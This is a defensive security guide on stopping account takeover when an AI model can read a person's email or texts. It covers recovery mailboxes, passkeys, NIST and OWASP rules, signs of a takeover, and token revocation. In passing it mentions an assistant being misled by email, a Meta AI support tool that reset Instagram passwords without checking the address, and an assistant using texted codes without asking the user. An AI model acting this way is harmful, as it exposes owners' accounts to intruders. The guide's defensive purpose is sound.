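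Ready-made security rules can treat a tool as safe because it only reads data. PolicyLayer, which sells controls on agents' tools, classifies an email tool called "extract_codes" as read-only and describes read-only tools as "safe to allow by default". The tool changes nothing in the mailbox, but the code it returns may be all that someone needs to log in. Anyone using such rules with a personal inbox should block that tool or require approval for each use.

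## Recovery that does not depend on a readable inbox

Filters and separate mailboxes keep security messages away from an assistant. An owner can also change the accounts so that the messages the assistant reads can no longer be used to access them. The owner controls some of these changes, but others depend on what each service allows.

### An order of work for the owner

Services often send a confirmation code to the old address when a customer changes recovery settings, so the owner should disconnect any assistant before starting. The work then goes in this order:

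1. Secure the main mailbox and any mailbox that can recover it. Each should require an authenticator app or a passkey, and neither should accept a texted code alone.
2. Open a new mailbox for recovery messages only, and move the most valuable accounts to it.
3. Add a passkey or an authenticator app to those accounts.
4. Save each account's recovery codes offline, and log in once with the new method to make sure it works.
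5. Delete the old email address and phone number from the recovery settings, then click "Forgot password?" and see where the message goes.

Saving the codes before deleting the old address prevents a lockout if the new method fails. The deletion is easy to forget. Under NIST's rules, a service must let customers register at least two recovery addresses, and it sends the code to whichever one the person recovering the account chooses. If the owner adds a new address but leaves the old one in place, someone who can read the old inbox can still have the code sent there.

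The recovery mailbox helps only if the assistant can't see it. It shouldn't forward to the main mailbox, show notifications on a phone where the assistant can read them, or stay logged in on a browser the assistant operates. It also shouldn't be recoverable with a code sent to the main mailbox, because anyone reading the main mailbox could use that code to get into the recovery mailbox too.

The woman with ten accounts would get these results:

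| Changes so far | Exposed if the assistant reads email | Exposed if it reads email and texts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Both mailboxes recoverable only with an app code | 3 | 5 |
| Social network and insurer moved to the recovery mailbox, and the social network's phone number deleted | 1 | 2 |
| Shop moved too, and a PIN added to the messaging app | 0 | 0 |

Moving the social network also protects the music service, which accepts the social network's login. After the third row, only the shop and the messaging app remain, and she might reasonably leave the shop as it is if it has no saved card.

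A recovery mailbox can be lost if nobody uses it. Tuta, an encrypted email provider, disables free accounts after six months without use. *A Mixed-Methods Study on User Experiences and Challenges of Recovery Codes* (Höltervennhoff, Wöhler et al., 2024) found 23 Reddit threads from people who had lost Tuta accounts this way. The owner should therefore log in to the recovery mailbox every few months.

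### Why a passkey may change nothing

A passkey is a login credential that stays on a device and works on only one website. The device holds a private key, and the website holds the matching public key. At login, the website sends a random challenge, the owner gives a fingerprint or PIN, the device signs the challenge, and the website checks the signature. The device picks the key by the website's domain name, so a fake site can't obtain a usable signature. The website doesn't send a code to an inbox, where an assistant could read it.

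However, adding a passkey doesn't remove the other ways into an account. At the online shop, it only adds {passkey} to the sets of proofs the account accepts. The set {emailed link} remains, so someone who can read the owner's inbox can still get in. When the owner uses the passkey, it makes logging in easier and gives some protection against fake websites.

The passkey protects the account from someone who can read the inbox if the service asks for it after a password reset, or lets the owner turn off email resets. The reset test in step 5 should show which applies. The owner can reset the password through the emailed link, then check whether the new password alone is enough to log in. If it is, moving the recovery address is the only protection that service offers.

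Many passkeys also sync between devices through an Apple or Google account. NIST classes the keys of these passkeys as exportable because copies can leave the device that made them. The syncing account therefore needs protection as strong as that of the accounts the passkeys open. The company may ask for more than a login before it releases the keys, such as the PIN of one of the owner's devices. Still, if the same account also handles the owner's main mailbox, syncing is another reason to secure that mailbox first.

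### Where people keep recovery codes

NIST requires a saved recovery code to contain at least 64 random bits, which gives about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possibilities. The service stores only a hash of the code and, once the customer has used it, issues a new one that the customer must save.

Tuta can't send a reset link to a customer who is locked out, and it can't decrypt the customer's mail. Recovery relies on a saved code of 16 four-character words. A customer without two-factor login needs either the password or the code. A customer with it needs any two of the password, the second factor and the code. None of these combinations includes an email or text message, so reading another inbox doesn't help an intruder.

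Höltervennhoff and colleagues surveyed 281 Tuta users, of whom 229 knew about the recovery code. A third of those (78) kept it in a password manager, 32 had written it down and 25 had printed it. 29 had saved it as a file and nine had put it in cloud storage, where an assistant with access to the owner's files might find it. Only 145 knew how to view or replace their code.

Only 34 mentioned more than one copy or method. A second copy is easy to make and protects against losing the first. If each copy has a 5 per cent chance of being lost by the time the owner needs it, and the losses are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.05², or 0.25 per cent. The losses aren't independent if both copies are sheets of paper in the same drawer, so one should be kept in another building.

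### Asking for the existing second factor

Unlike its customers, a service can change what a reset requires. The most direct change is to require the account's existing second factor as well as the emailed code or link.

Büttner, Pedersen and colleagues tested LinkedIn's account recovery in early 2023 (*Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?*, 2024). After the emailed code, LinkedIn also required a code from the test account's second factor, whether that was an authenticator app or text messages. It refused to recover an account by phone when the same number was the second factor, since the phone would then have been enough on its own. The refusal was right, although customers saw an inaccurate error message that LinkedIn told the researchers it wouldn't fix soon. LinkedIn also accepted a copy of an identity document, which the researchers did not test because it would have revealed who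 they were.

NIST writes its guidelines for US government services, though other organisations use them too. To recover an account with two-factor login, it requires one of the following:

- two recovery codes of different kinds, from saved codes, codes sent to a registered address, and codes sent to a trusted person the customer has named;
- one recovery code plus a login method the account already has;
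- a repeat of the identity check the customer passed when opening the account, if there was one.

Emailed and texted recovery codes count as the same kind because the service sends both to a registered address, so someone who reads both inboxes can't use them as the two recovery codes. But the second option appears to leave a gap. A phone that receives texted login codes is itself a login method, so that person could apparently satisfy the rule with an emailed recovery code and a texted login code.

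NIST's guidelines accept a single recovery code for an account with only a password. The code can come by email, so access to the inbox can be enough to take over the account. Stricter recovery rules apply only after the customer turns on a second factor. Services that don't follow the guidelines may not apply those rules even then, since some remove the second factor for anyone who controls the mailbox.

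Codes sent to a trusted person go to that person's inbox instead of the owner's, and that inbox may have its own assistant. NIST allows an extra 24 hours for the person to pass the code on. It also tells services to remind customers of their chosen contacts every year, which seems wise, since Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite earlier research in which people often forgot whom they had picked. A service can also post a code on paper, which is slow but keeps the code out of any inbox an assistant can read. Posted codes may stay valid for 21 days within the contiguous United States and 30 days elsewhere.

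### Waiting periods and limited sessions

A waiting period gives the owner time to stop a recovery they didn't request. Büttner and colleagues found that Google sometimes waited 48 hours before sending the reset email and notified the account owner in the meantime. The delay works only if the owner sees a notice. NIST requires services to support at least two notification addresses and to send notice of a recovery to every email address and phone number among them. If the only other address on file is the one that received the recovery code, the notice must also go by post.

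Sending notices to several places matters more when an assistant handles the mail, because an owner who reads only the assistant's morning summary sees a warning only if the assistant mentions it. A text or an app notification reaches the owner directly.

The wait should delay the person requesting recovery and not affect the owner's existing logins. OWASP warns against locking an account in response to reset requests, because anyone who knew the username could then lock the owner out. A service that froze accounts for 48 hours after each request would create the same problem.

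Services can also limit what a recovered session may do. OWASP advises that a texted reset code should open a restricted session that permits only a password change. A service could go further and block large payments, data downloads and changes to recovery addresses for a few days after any recovery. An intruder could still read what is in the account, but during that time couldn't remove the owner's means of recovering it. This would rarely inconvenience genuine customers, since few people who have just forgotten a password need to change their recovery address the same day.

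OWASP's remaining advice on reset links mostly concerns leaks outside the inbox. Developers should hard-code the website's address in the link instead of copying it from the request, because an attacker can forge the request so that the link leads to their own server. The reset page should also stop the browser from sending its address, which contains the token, to other websites. Services need both measures, but neither stops someone who reads the genuine link in the customer's email.

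### Checks on device and location

Risk checks during recovery compare the browser, network address and similar details with the account's past logins. How much they help depends on the challenge that follows an unusual request.

Büttner and colleagues studied Google's account recovery between October 2021 and March 2022, using four accounts and varying whether Google had seen the browser and network address before. From an unfamiliar browser, Google first asked for an old password, but the researchers could skip the question. If the owner's phone was logged in to the account, Google showed a "Yes, it's me" button on it. When both the browser and the network were unfamiliar, the owner also had to pick a matching number on the phone.

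Using a familiar browser made the most difference for accounts that had texted codes as a second factor, when the researchers acted as if they couldn't open the mailbox. They could confirm the phone number, register a new email address and receive a reset there after the 48-hour wait, but Google wouldn't let them in from an unfamiliar browser without the mailbox.

This is worrying for an owner whose assistant runs on their laptop and can read their texts. The browser is familiar to Google and the assistant can read the code, so the waiting period was the main obstacle left under Google's rules at the time, which may have changed since. The researchers saw the procedure vary from day to day even for the same account, which suggests that Google weighs more than the two details they tested.

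For the other four services, the researchers logged in to new test accounts more than 20 times over about six weeks, and also included some older accounts. They then requested recovery from the usual browser and again through Tor Browser, which hides the user's location and is treated as suspicious by many services. None of the accounts in this comparison had a second factor.

| Service | From the usual browser | From Tor Browser |
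|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Emailed code | CAPTCHA, then emailed code |
| Amazon | Emailed code, with a CAPTCHA in some tests | Emailed code, with a CAPTCHA in some tests |
| GOG, a game shop | CAPTCHA, then emailed link | CAPTCHA, then emailed link |
| Dropbox | Emailed link | Emailed link |

LinkedIn repeated its CAPTCHA up to five times, usually more times when the request seemed to come from another continent. Amazon's CAPTCHA didn't follow a clear pattern, but one older account got it only through Tor, so the researchers concluded that Amazon assesses risk in some way.

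Someone who could read the owner's mail would have got into all four of these services after solving, at most, some puzzles. Büttner and colleagues rank the challenges in four levels: nothing, a CAPTCHA, questions about the account, and an existing second factor. Old mail contains the answers to some of those questions, so the third level may be little better than the second against someone who can read the inbox. Only the fourth level requires something that might not be in the mail.

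The researchers chose these services because they were known to check for risk at login, so a typical service probably checks less during recovery. The researchers also couldn't see how the services calculated risk. They saw no challenge at Dropbox or GOG, but those services may still use one in some cases.

### The move away from texted codes

NIST classifies login codes sent over the phone network as "restricted", the only login method in that category. A service that uses them must offer an unrestricted alternative, warn customers of the risk and plan for when the codes are no longer acceptable. NIST also suggests checking for a recent SIM change or number transfer before sending a code. That check may detect a thief who has taken over the number, but not an assistant reading texts on the owner's own phone.

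NIST treats a texted code as a separate channel only if the device doesn't leak information between channels "without the claimant's participation". An assistant breaks this condition if it reads a code from the texts and types it into a web page on the same phone without asking the user, and the service has no obvious way to tell.

Large companies are dropping login codes sent by text. Microsoft (2026) announced that it would make passkeys the default in Entra ID, its login system for organisations, from 1 September 2026, and stop delivering codes by text and voice call on 1 February 2027. Organisations that want to keep these codes will have to use a telecom provider from Microsoft's security store, according to an updated notice to administrators (Microsoft, 2026).

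Microsoft is phasing out texts for login and recovery on personal accounts, and describes SMS as a leading source of fraud. It is replacing them with passkeys and verified email addresses. According to Microsoft's help page, customers adding a new method may be offered only a recovery email address, Microsoft's authenticator app or a passkey.

This change helps an owner whose assistant reads texts, but it can hurt one whose assistant reads email, because replacing a phone number with their main email address moves recovery into the inbox the assistant sees. Customers prompted to replace their number can avoid this by choosing the passkey or app, or by giving the address of a recovery mailbox.

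Bank regulators have gone further in one respect by including email. DWIZ News' *SMS o One Time Passwords, bawal na para sa malalaking online transactions* (2026) reports that, as of 25 June 2026, the Philippine central bank bars banks and e-wallets from using texted or emailed one-time codes for large online transactions. Husain's *UAE banking explained* describes how banks in the United Arab Emirates are replacing texted codes for online payments with approval in the bank's app, backed by a fingerprint or face scan.

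These changes concern payments. An account owner still needs to know how the bank sets up its app on a new phone, because if a texted code and some personal details are enough, someone who can read the texts may be able to approve payments from their own device.

### What lockouts cost

Stricter recovery also keeps out genuine owners, and this doesn't seem to be rare. Amft and colleagues pretended to lose a phone and tried to recover 71 accounts they owned, but lost access to 30 of them. Of the 29 people in the Tuta survey who had tried to recover their account, 20 succeeded and 7 lost it, 2 of them after entering a recovery code that didn't work. That is a loss rate of 24 per cent, but with so few people the true rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 44 per cent. The survey also went out in a newsletter to current users, so it probably missed many people who had lost their accounts for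 good.

Strict recovery rules can also protect an intruder, because a service that can't override them can't return a stolen account. Two of the seven said that someone had hacked their account, and one wrote that there was "No chance of recovery then!" This is a good reason for a waiting period before anyone can replace the recovery codes.

O'Connor (2026), in *The customer authentication gap banks can't afford to ignore*, argues that banks' multi-step logins have made it harder for many disabled customers to reach their accounts. The article is an opinion piece, so it is weak evidence of how large the problem is, but a service that stops using texts and email should still check that its customers can use what replaces them.

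Services settle this trade-off differently. IDPro, an association for people who work on login systems, describes it as a three-way trade-off between privacy, security and continued access. Its example is Reddit, where a user who loses the password, the second-factor devices and the backup codes loses the account permanently. OWASP, by contrast, says that users must always have a way back into their accounts, even if they have to prove their identity to support staff.

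Tuta's customers were divided too. About 69 per cent thought losing their account would be severe, yet 66 per cent valued privacy more than guaranteed access. Just over half wanted an additional or different recovery option, and 17 per cent wanted email recovery, which would let someone who can read the recovery inbox get into the account.

An owner can use different recovery policies for different accounts. Strict recovery makes most sense for the mailboxes, the password manager and the few accounts that hold money or give access to other accounts. Email recovery is fine for a newspaper login, where a lockout would be a bigger nuisance than a takeover.

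### When support becomes the weak point

An intruder can also request any recovery exception made for genuine customers. Tuta's support staff can't decrypt a mailbox, so nobody can talk them into handing over its contents. But paying customers who lose their account can move its email address to a new account by showing receipts for past payments. An intruder who found those receipts in another inbox might try the same, and if it worked, would receive any reset links sent to that address.

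AI support agents can make such mistakes at scale. *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (Muncaster, 2026, Infosecurity Magazine) reports that intruders were able to reset Instagram passwords through Meta's AI support tool because the system failed to check the email address they gave. Only accounts without two-factor login were vulnerable, according to *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026).

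The intruders received the reset links at their own addresses, so they didn't need to read anyone's mail. A second factor would have protected these owners, but moving recovery to a private mailbox would not have. Meta said that the AI tool had worked as intended and that the fault was in separate code, which should have compared the address with the one on the account. That check belongs in ordinary code whether the support agent is a person or a chatbot, because either could be persuaded to skip it. Meta has since disabled the chatbot and removed the code that let it reset accounts.

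## Noticing a takeover and undoing it

An owner who has limited what the assistant sees and tightened account recovery may still have an account taken over. The first signs usually appear in the inbox.

### Reset messages that nobody requested

The earliest sign is a reset email or code that the owner didn't request. It is also the weakest, because anyone who knows a username or email address can trigger one.

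On 1 September 2026, many users of the social network X began reporting unexpected password-reset emails and codes, according to Malwarebytes' *X Money rollout linked to password-reset attacks* (2026). X had opened its payments service, X Money, to all Premium and Premium+ subscribers the day before. Euronews' *X's new payments app X Money hit by mass hacking attempt* (2026) reports a theory that attackers were entering public usernames in the reset form in bulk. X said it had found no evidence of a breach or of any successful takeover.

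IntelFusions' *X blames password reset flood on payments launch* (2026) cautions that the timing of the reset emails doesn't prove a link to the X Money launch, and notes that Instagram users had received a similar flood earlier in the year. Instagram said it had fixed a flaw that let an outsider request the emails. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Instagram floods users with password reset emails*, Instagram tells people who didn't request a reset that they needn't do anything. That is reasonable advice if nobody else reads their mail, but an assistant or a thief who reads it too now has a working reset link.

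One unrequested password reset email does little to prove that an intruder is reading the owner's inbox. Suppose, using invented figures, that one owner in 10,000 has such an intruder, that the intruder is certain to trigger a reset email this month, and that 2 per cent of other owners get one anyway. The chance that an owner who receives one has an intruder is then about 0.5 per cent (0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.02)). During a wave of reset emails that reaches half of all users, the chance is about 0.02 per cent, only twice what it was before the email came.

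An unrequested second-factor code deserves more attention, because a service usually sends one only after somebody has entered the right password. Requests at several unrelated services within a few minutes suggest that somebody is targeting the owner, although that person may have only the address. In either case, the owner should go directly to the service's website and check its list of recent logins. IntelFusions warns that a flood of genuine reset emails can hide fake ones, so links in the messages aren't safe to use.

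### Messages already read, or missing

An assistant with read-only access can read a password reset email without marking it as read. Gmail stores unread status as a label, and the gmail.readonly scope doesn't let an app change labels. A reset email that still looks unread may therefore have been opened already.

If a reset email shows as read and the owner never opened it, somebody probably opened it in a browser or mail program. An assistant that operates the owner's browser would leave the same trace. An app with gmail.modify could mark the message unread again or move it to the trash.

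Owners rarely notice a missing message, because they don't know to look for it. The trash is the first place to check, since Ritmeester found his Kraken reset messages there. Another clue is a reset that appears in a service's activity list but has no matching email in the inbox.

### Notices of a login or a change

A notice that a password or recovery address has changed, or that a new device has logged in, is much stronger evidence of a takeover than a reset email, because somebody has already got into the account. In the Reddit thefts, the notice came a few minutes after the reset email, so an owner who spots that email has little time to act. After a takeover through a sign-in link, a new-login notice may be the only sign, if the service sends one.

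| Sign | Can an assistant with read-only access hide it? | Can one that can also change the mailbox hide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested reset email or code | No | Yes, by deleting it |
| Reset email that shows as read | A read-only connector doesn't leave this sign | Yes, by marking it unread |
| Notice emailed to the same inbox | No | Yes, by deleting it |
| Notice sent to another address or phone | No | No, unless it can delete messages there too |
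| Old password no longer works | No | No |
| Entry in an organisation's mail log | No | No, but deleting the email can keep it out of a search |

The middle column no longer applies once the assistant gets into the mailbox account itself, which someone who can read both the woman's email and her texts could do. A summary can omit a notice, so owners should still check the inbox themselves now and then.

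### What an organisation's logs record

Organisations can check which messages an app has opened. Google's *Schema for Gmail logs in BigQuery* lists an event for an application accessing a message on a user's behalf. According to Google's *Gmail log events*, administrators can search by subject line and by OAuth client ID, which identifies the app. Since an update announced in *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025), the log also covers messages that Gemini reads for a user.

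A separate log, which Google describes in *OAuth log events*, shows when users granted or withdrew an app's access and for which scopes. On some plans, including Enterprise Standard and Enterprise Plus, it also records each request the app made and the size of the reply.

Microsoft's equivalent record, MailItemsAccessed, is on by default for users with E3 or E5 licences. It covers every way of fetching mail, including the type of interface AI connectors use. For individual messages, the log lists the message's ID and the program and IP address used to access it. When desktop Outlook downloads a whole folder, the log lists only the folder, and Microsoft advises investigators to assume that an intruder who downloaded a folder this way has everything in it.

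A log entry showing that an assistant opened a reset email is weak evidence of a takeover, because an assistant that summarises the inbox opens every message. The timing can be stronger evidence. If an assistant normally runs at eight in the morning and the log shows it opening a reset email at 3:02, seconds after the email arrived, something unusual has happened. If the assistant processes each email on arrival, it opens every email within seconds, so the investigator has to check whether a password change or login followed. Someone using a stolen token appears in the log under the assistant's name, so an unfamiliar IP address may be the only difference.

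According to Google's *Data retention and lag times*, Google keeps Gmail and OAuth log events for six months, and administrators can't change that period. Its email log search goes back only 30 days. Microsoft keeps audit records for 180 days on its standard plan. On its premium plan, it keeps mail records for a year by default and for up to ten years with an extra licence. An organisation that discovers a takeover seven months later will have no record of it from Google's log or Microsoft's standard one unless it copied the records elsewhere.

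Google's search also misses permanently deleted messages, so an assistant with permission to delete mail permanently could remove a reset email from the results.

### The order of the response

An owner who thinks a takeover has happened should:

1. disconnect the assistant and revoke its tokens;
2. secure the mailbox;
3. change the password and end all sessions on each exposed account;
4. restore the recovery addresses, phone numbers and login methods;
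5. replace any passwords, keys and codes found in old mail;
6. tell the company that makes the assistant.

The assistant comes first because the later repairs send new codes and links to the mailbox. If the woman with ten accounts began by changing her shop password, anyone still reading her mail could request another reset and be back in the account within minutes. If money is already leaving an account, though, a call to the bank should come before everything else, because it can stop the loss without any email.

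Disconnecting the assistant inside the AI product may not be enough, because a thief could have a copy of the token. The owner should also remove the app in the mail provider's settings. An app connected to a Microsoft account keeps its permission after the owner stops using it, according to Pureinfotech, a website with guides to Windows. An assistant that reads mail through a logged-in browser isn't listed among the connected apps, so the owner has to log that browser out. One that reads texts loses access when the owner turns off its SMS permission and notification access on the phone.

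### Whether a new password cuts off the assistant

A connector usually holds two credentials. The access token lets it read mail and typically lasts about an hour. The refresh token lets it get new access tokens, so anyone who has the refresh token can keep reading mail for months.

Google cancels both when the owner changes the account password, if the tokens carry mail scopes. According to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, however, programs written in Apps Script keep their access, and an IMAP session that is already open can continue until its access token expires. A new password would therefore not cut off a home-made filter such as AgentCloak if it connects through Apps Script.

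According to a table in Microsoft's *Refresh tokens*, tokens held by a "confidential client" survive when users change or reset their own passwords. A confidential client is normally an app that runs on its maker's servers, as most commercial assistants do. The tokens also survive a reset by an administrator in the Azure portal, but not one in the Entra or Microsoft 365 admin centre.

| Action | Does it end a server-based assistant's mail access? |
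|---|---|
| Google: the owner changes the password | Yes, except for Apps Script and, for about an hour, open IMAP sessions |
| Microsoft: the user changes or resets the password | No |
| Microsoft: an administrator resets it in the Entra or Microsoft 365 admin centre | Yes, once the current access token ends |
| Microsoft: the user or an administrator revokes all refresh tokens | Yes, once the current access token ends |

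Waiting for a Microsoft token to expire is not a safe alternative. A refresh token normally lasts 90 days, and each use provides a new one. Microsoft doesn't cancel the old token, so a thief's copy keeps working even after the genuine app has switched to a newer one.

The old access token can sometimes be cut off before the hour is up. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) describes continuous access evaluation, a feature that lets Entra ID immediately notify other Microsoft services of events such as a password change or an administrator revoking a user's refresh tokens. A service that supports it can then refuse the old access token. After a password change alone, though, a server-based assistant would still have its refresh token and could apparently use it to get another access token, so ending its access depends on revoking the refresh tokens.

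### Securing the mailbox and the accounts behind it

Once the assistant no longer has access, the owner should change the mailbox password, log out all other devices and require an authenticator app or passkey. They should do the same for any mailbox that can be used to recover the main one. The owner should then look for forwarding addresses, filters, app passwords and scripts they don't recognise. They should also check the list of connected apps again, because an intruder who was still logged in could have approved a new one.

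For a work account, Microsoft advises administrators to disable the user, revoke the refresh tokens and disable the user's devices. This stops the user from obtaining new tokens, but Entra ID can't directly end sessions that other applications have issued. Those sessions last until they expire or someone ends them in each application.

Personal accounts have the same problem, so the third step is to work through the list of exposed accounts in the order the procedure marked them as exposed. The woman should secure her old mailbox before her airline account, because anyone still in the mailbox could reset the airline password again. For the same reason, she should secure the social network before the music service. Some services leave sessions open after a password reset, so she should also use the "log out everywhere" button where there is one. At Circle, a session that an intruder opened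 with an emailed code could otherwise last 28 days.

The owner should check the recovery settings after ending the intruder's sessions, because an intruder with an open session could change them back. The owner should delete every address, phone number and passkey that isn't theirs. The intruder can use any that remain to get back into the account later, even without access to the owner's inbox.

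### Old secrets, evidence and the vendor

The fifth step is to deal with whatever the intruder copied. Passwords sent by colleagues, saved recovery codes and long-lived links keep working after the owner has secured the mailbox. An organisation can start with the messages its log shows somebody opened, but Microsoft advises investigators to assume that an intruder saw more mail than the traces indicate. If a mailbox contains cloud keys or database passwords, as in the Varonis test, the company should replace them as soon as the mailbox is secure, because an intruder can use them without resetting anything.

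Reporting the takeover to the assistant's maker comes last because it doesn't stop the intruder. It still helps because the company can delete its stored copies of the mail and check whether someone has stolen other customers' tokens. If the owner suspects a stolen token, the report should go in earlier, alongside the repairs, because other people may be at risk.

The company will need evidence, including any email that may have misled the assistant. Owners should keep such messages and the reset emails until the investigation is over, even if they want to delete them. An organisation that uses Google can then still find them in the log search. Nobody should wait for the company's answer before starting repairs, as Anthropic took a month to close Zenity Labs' first report.
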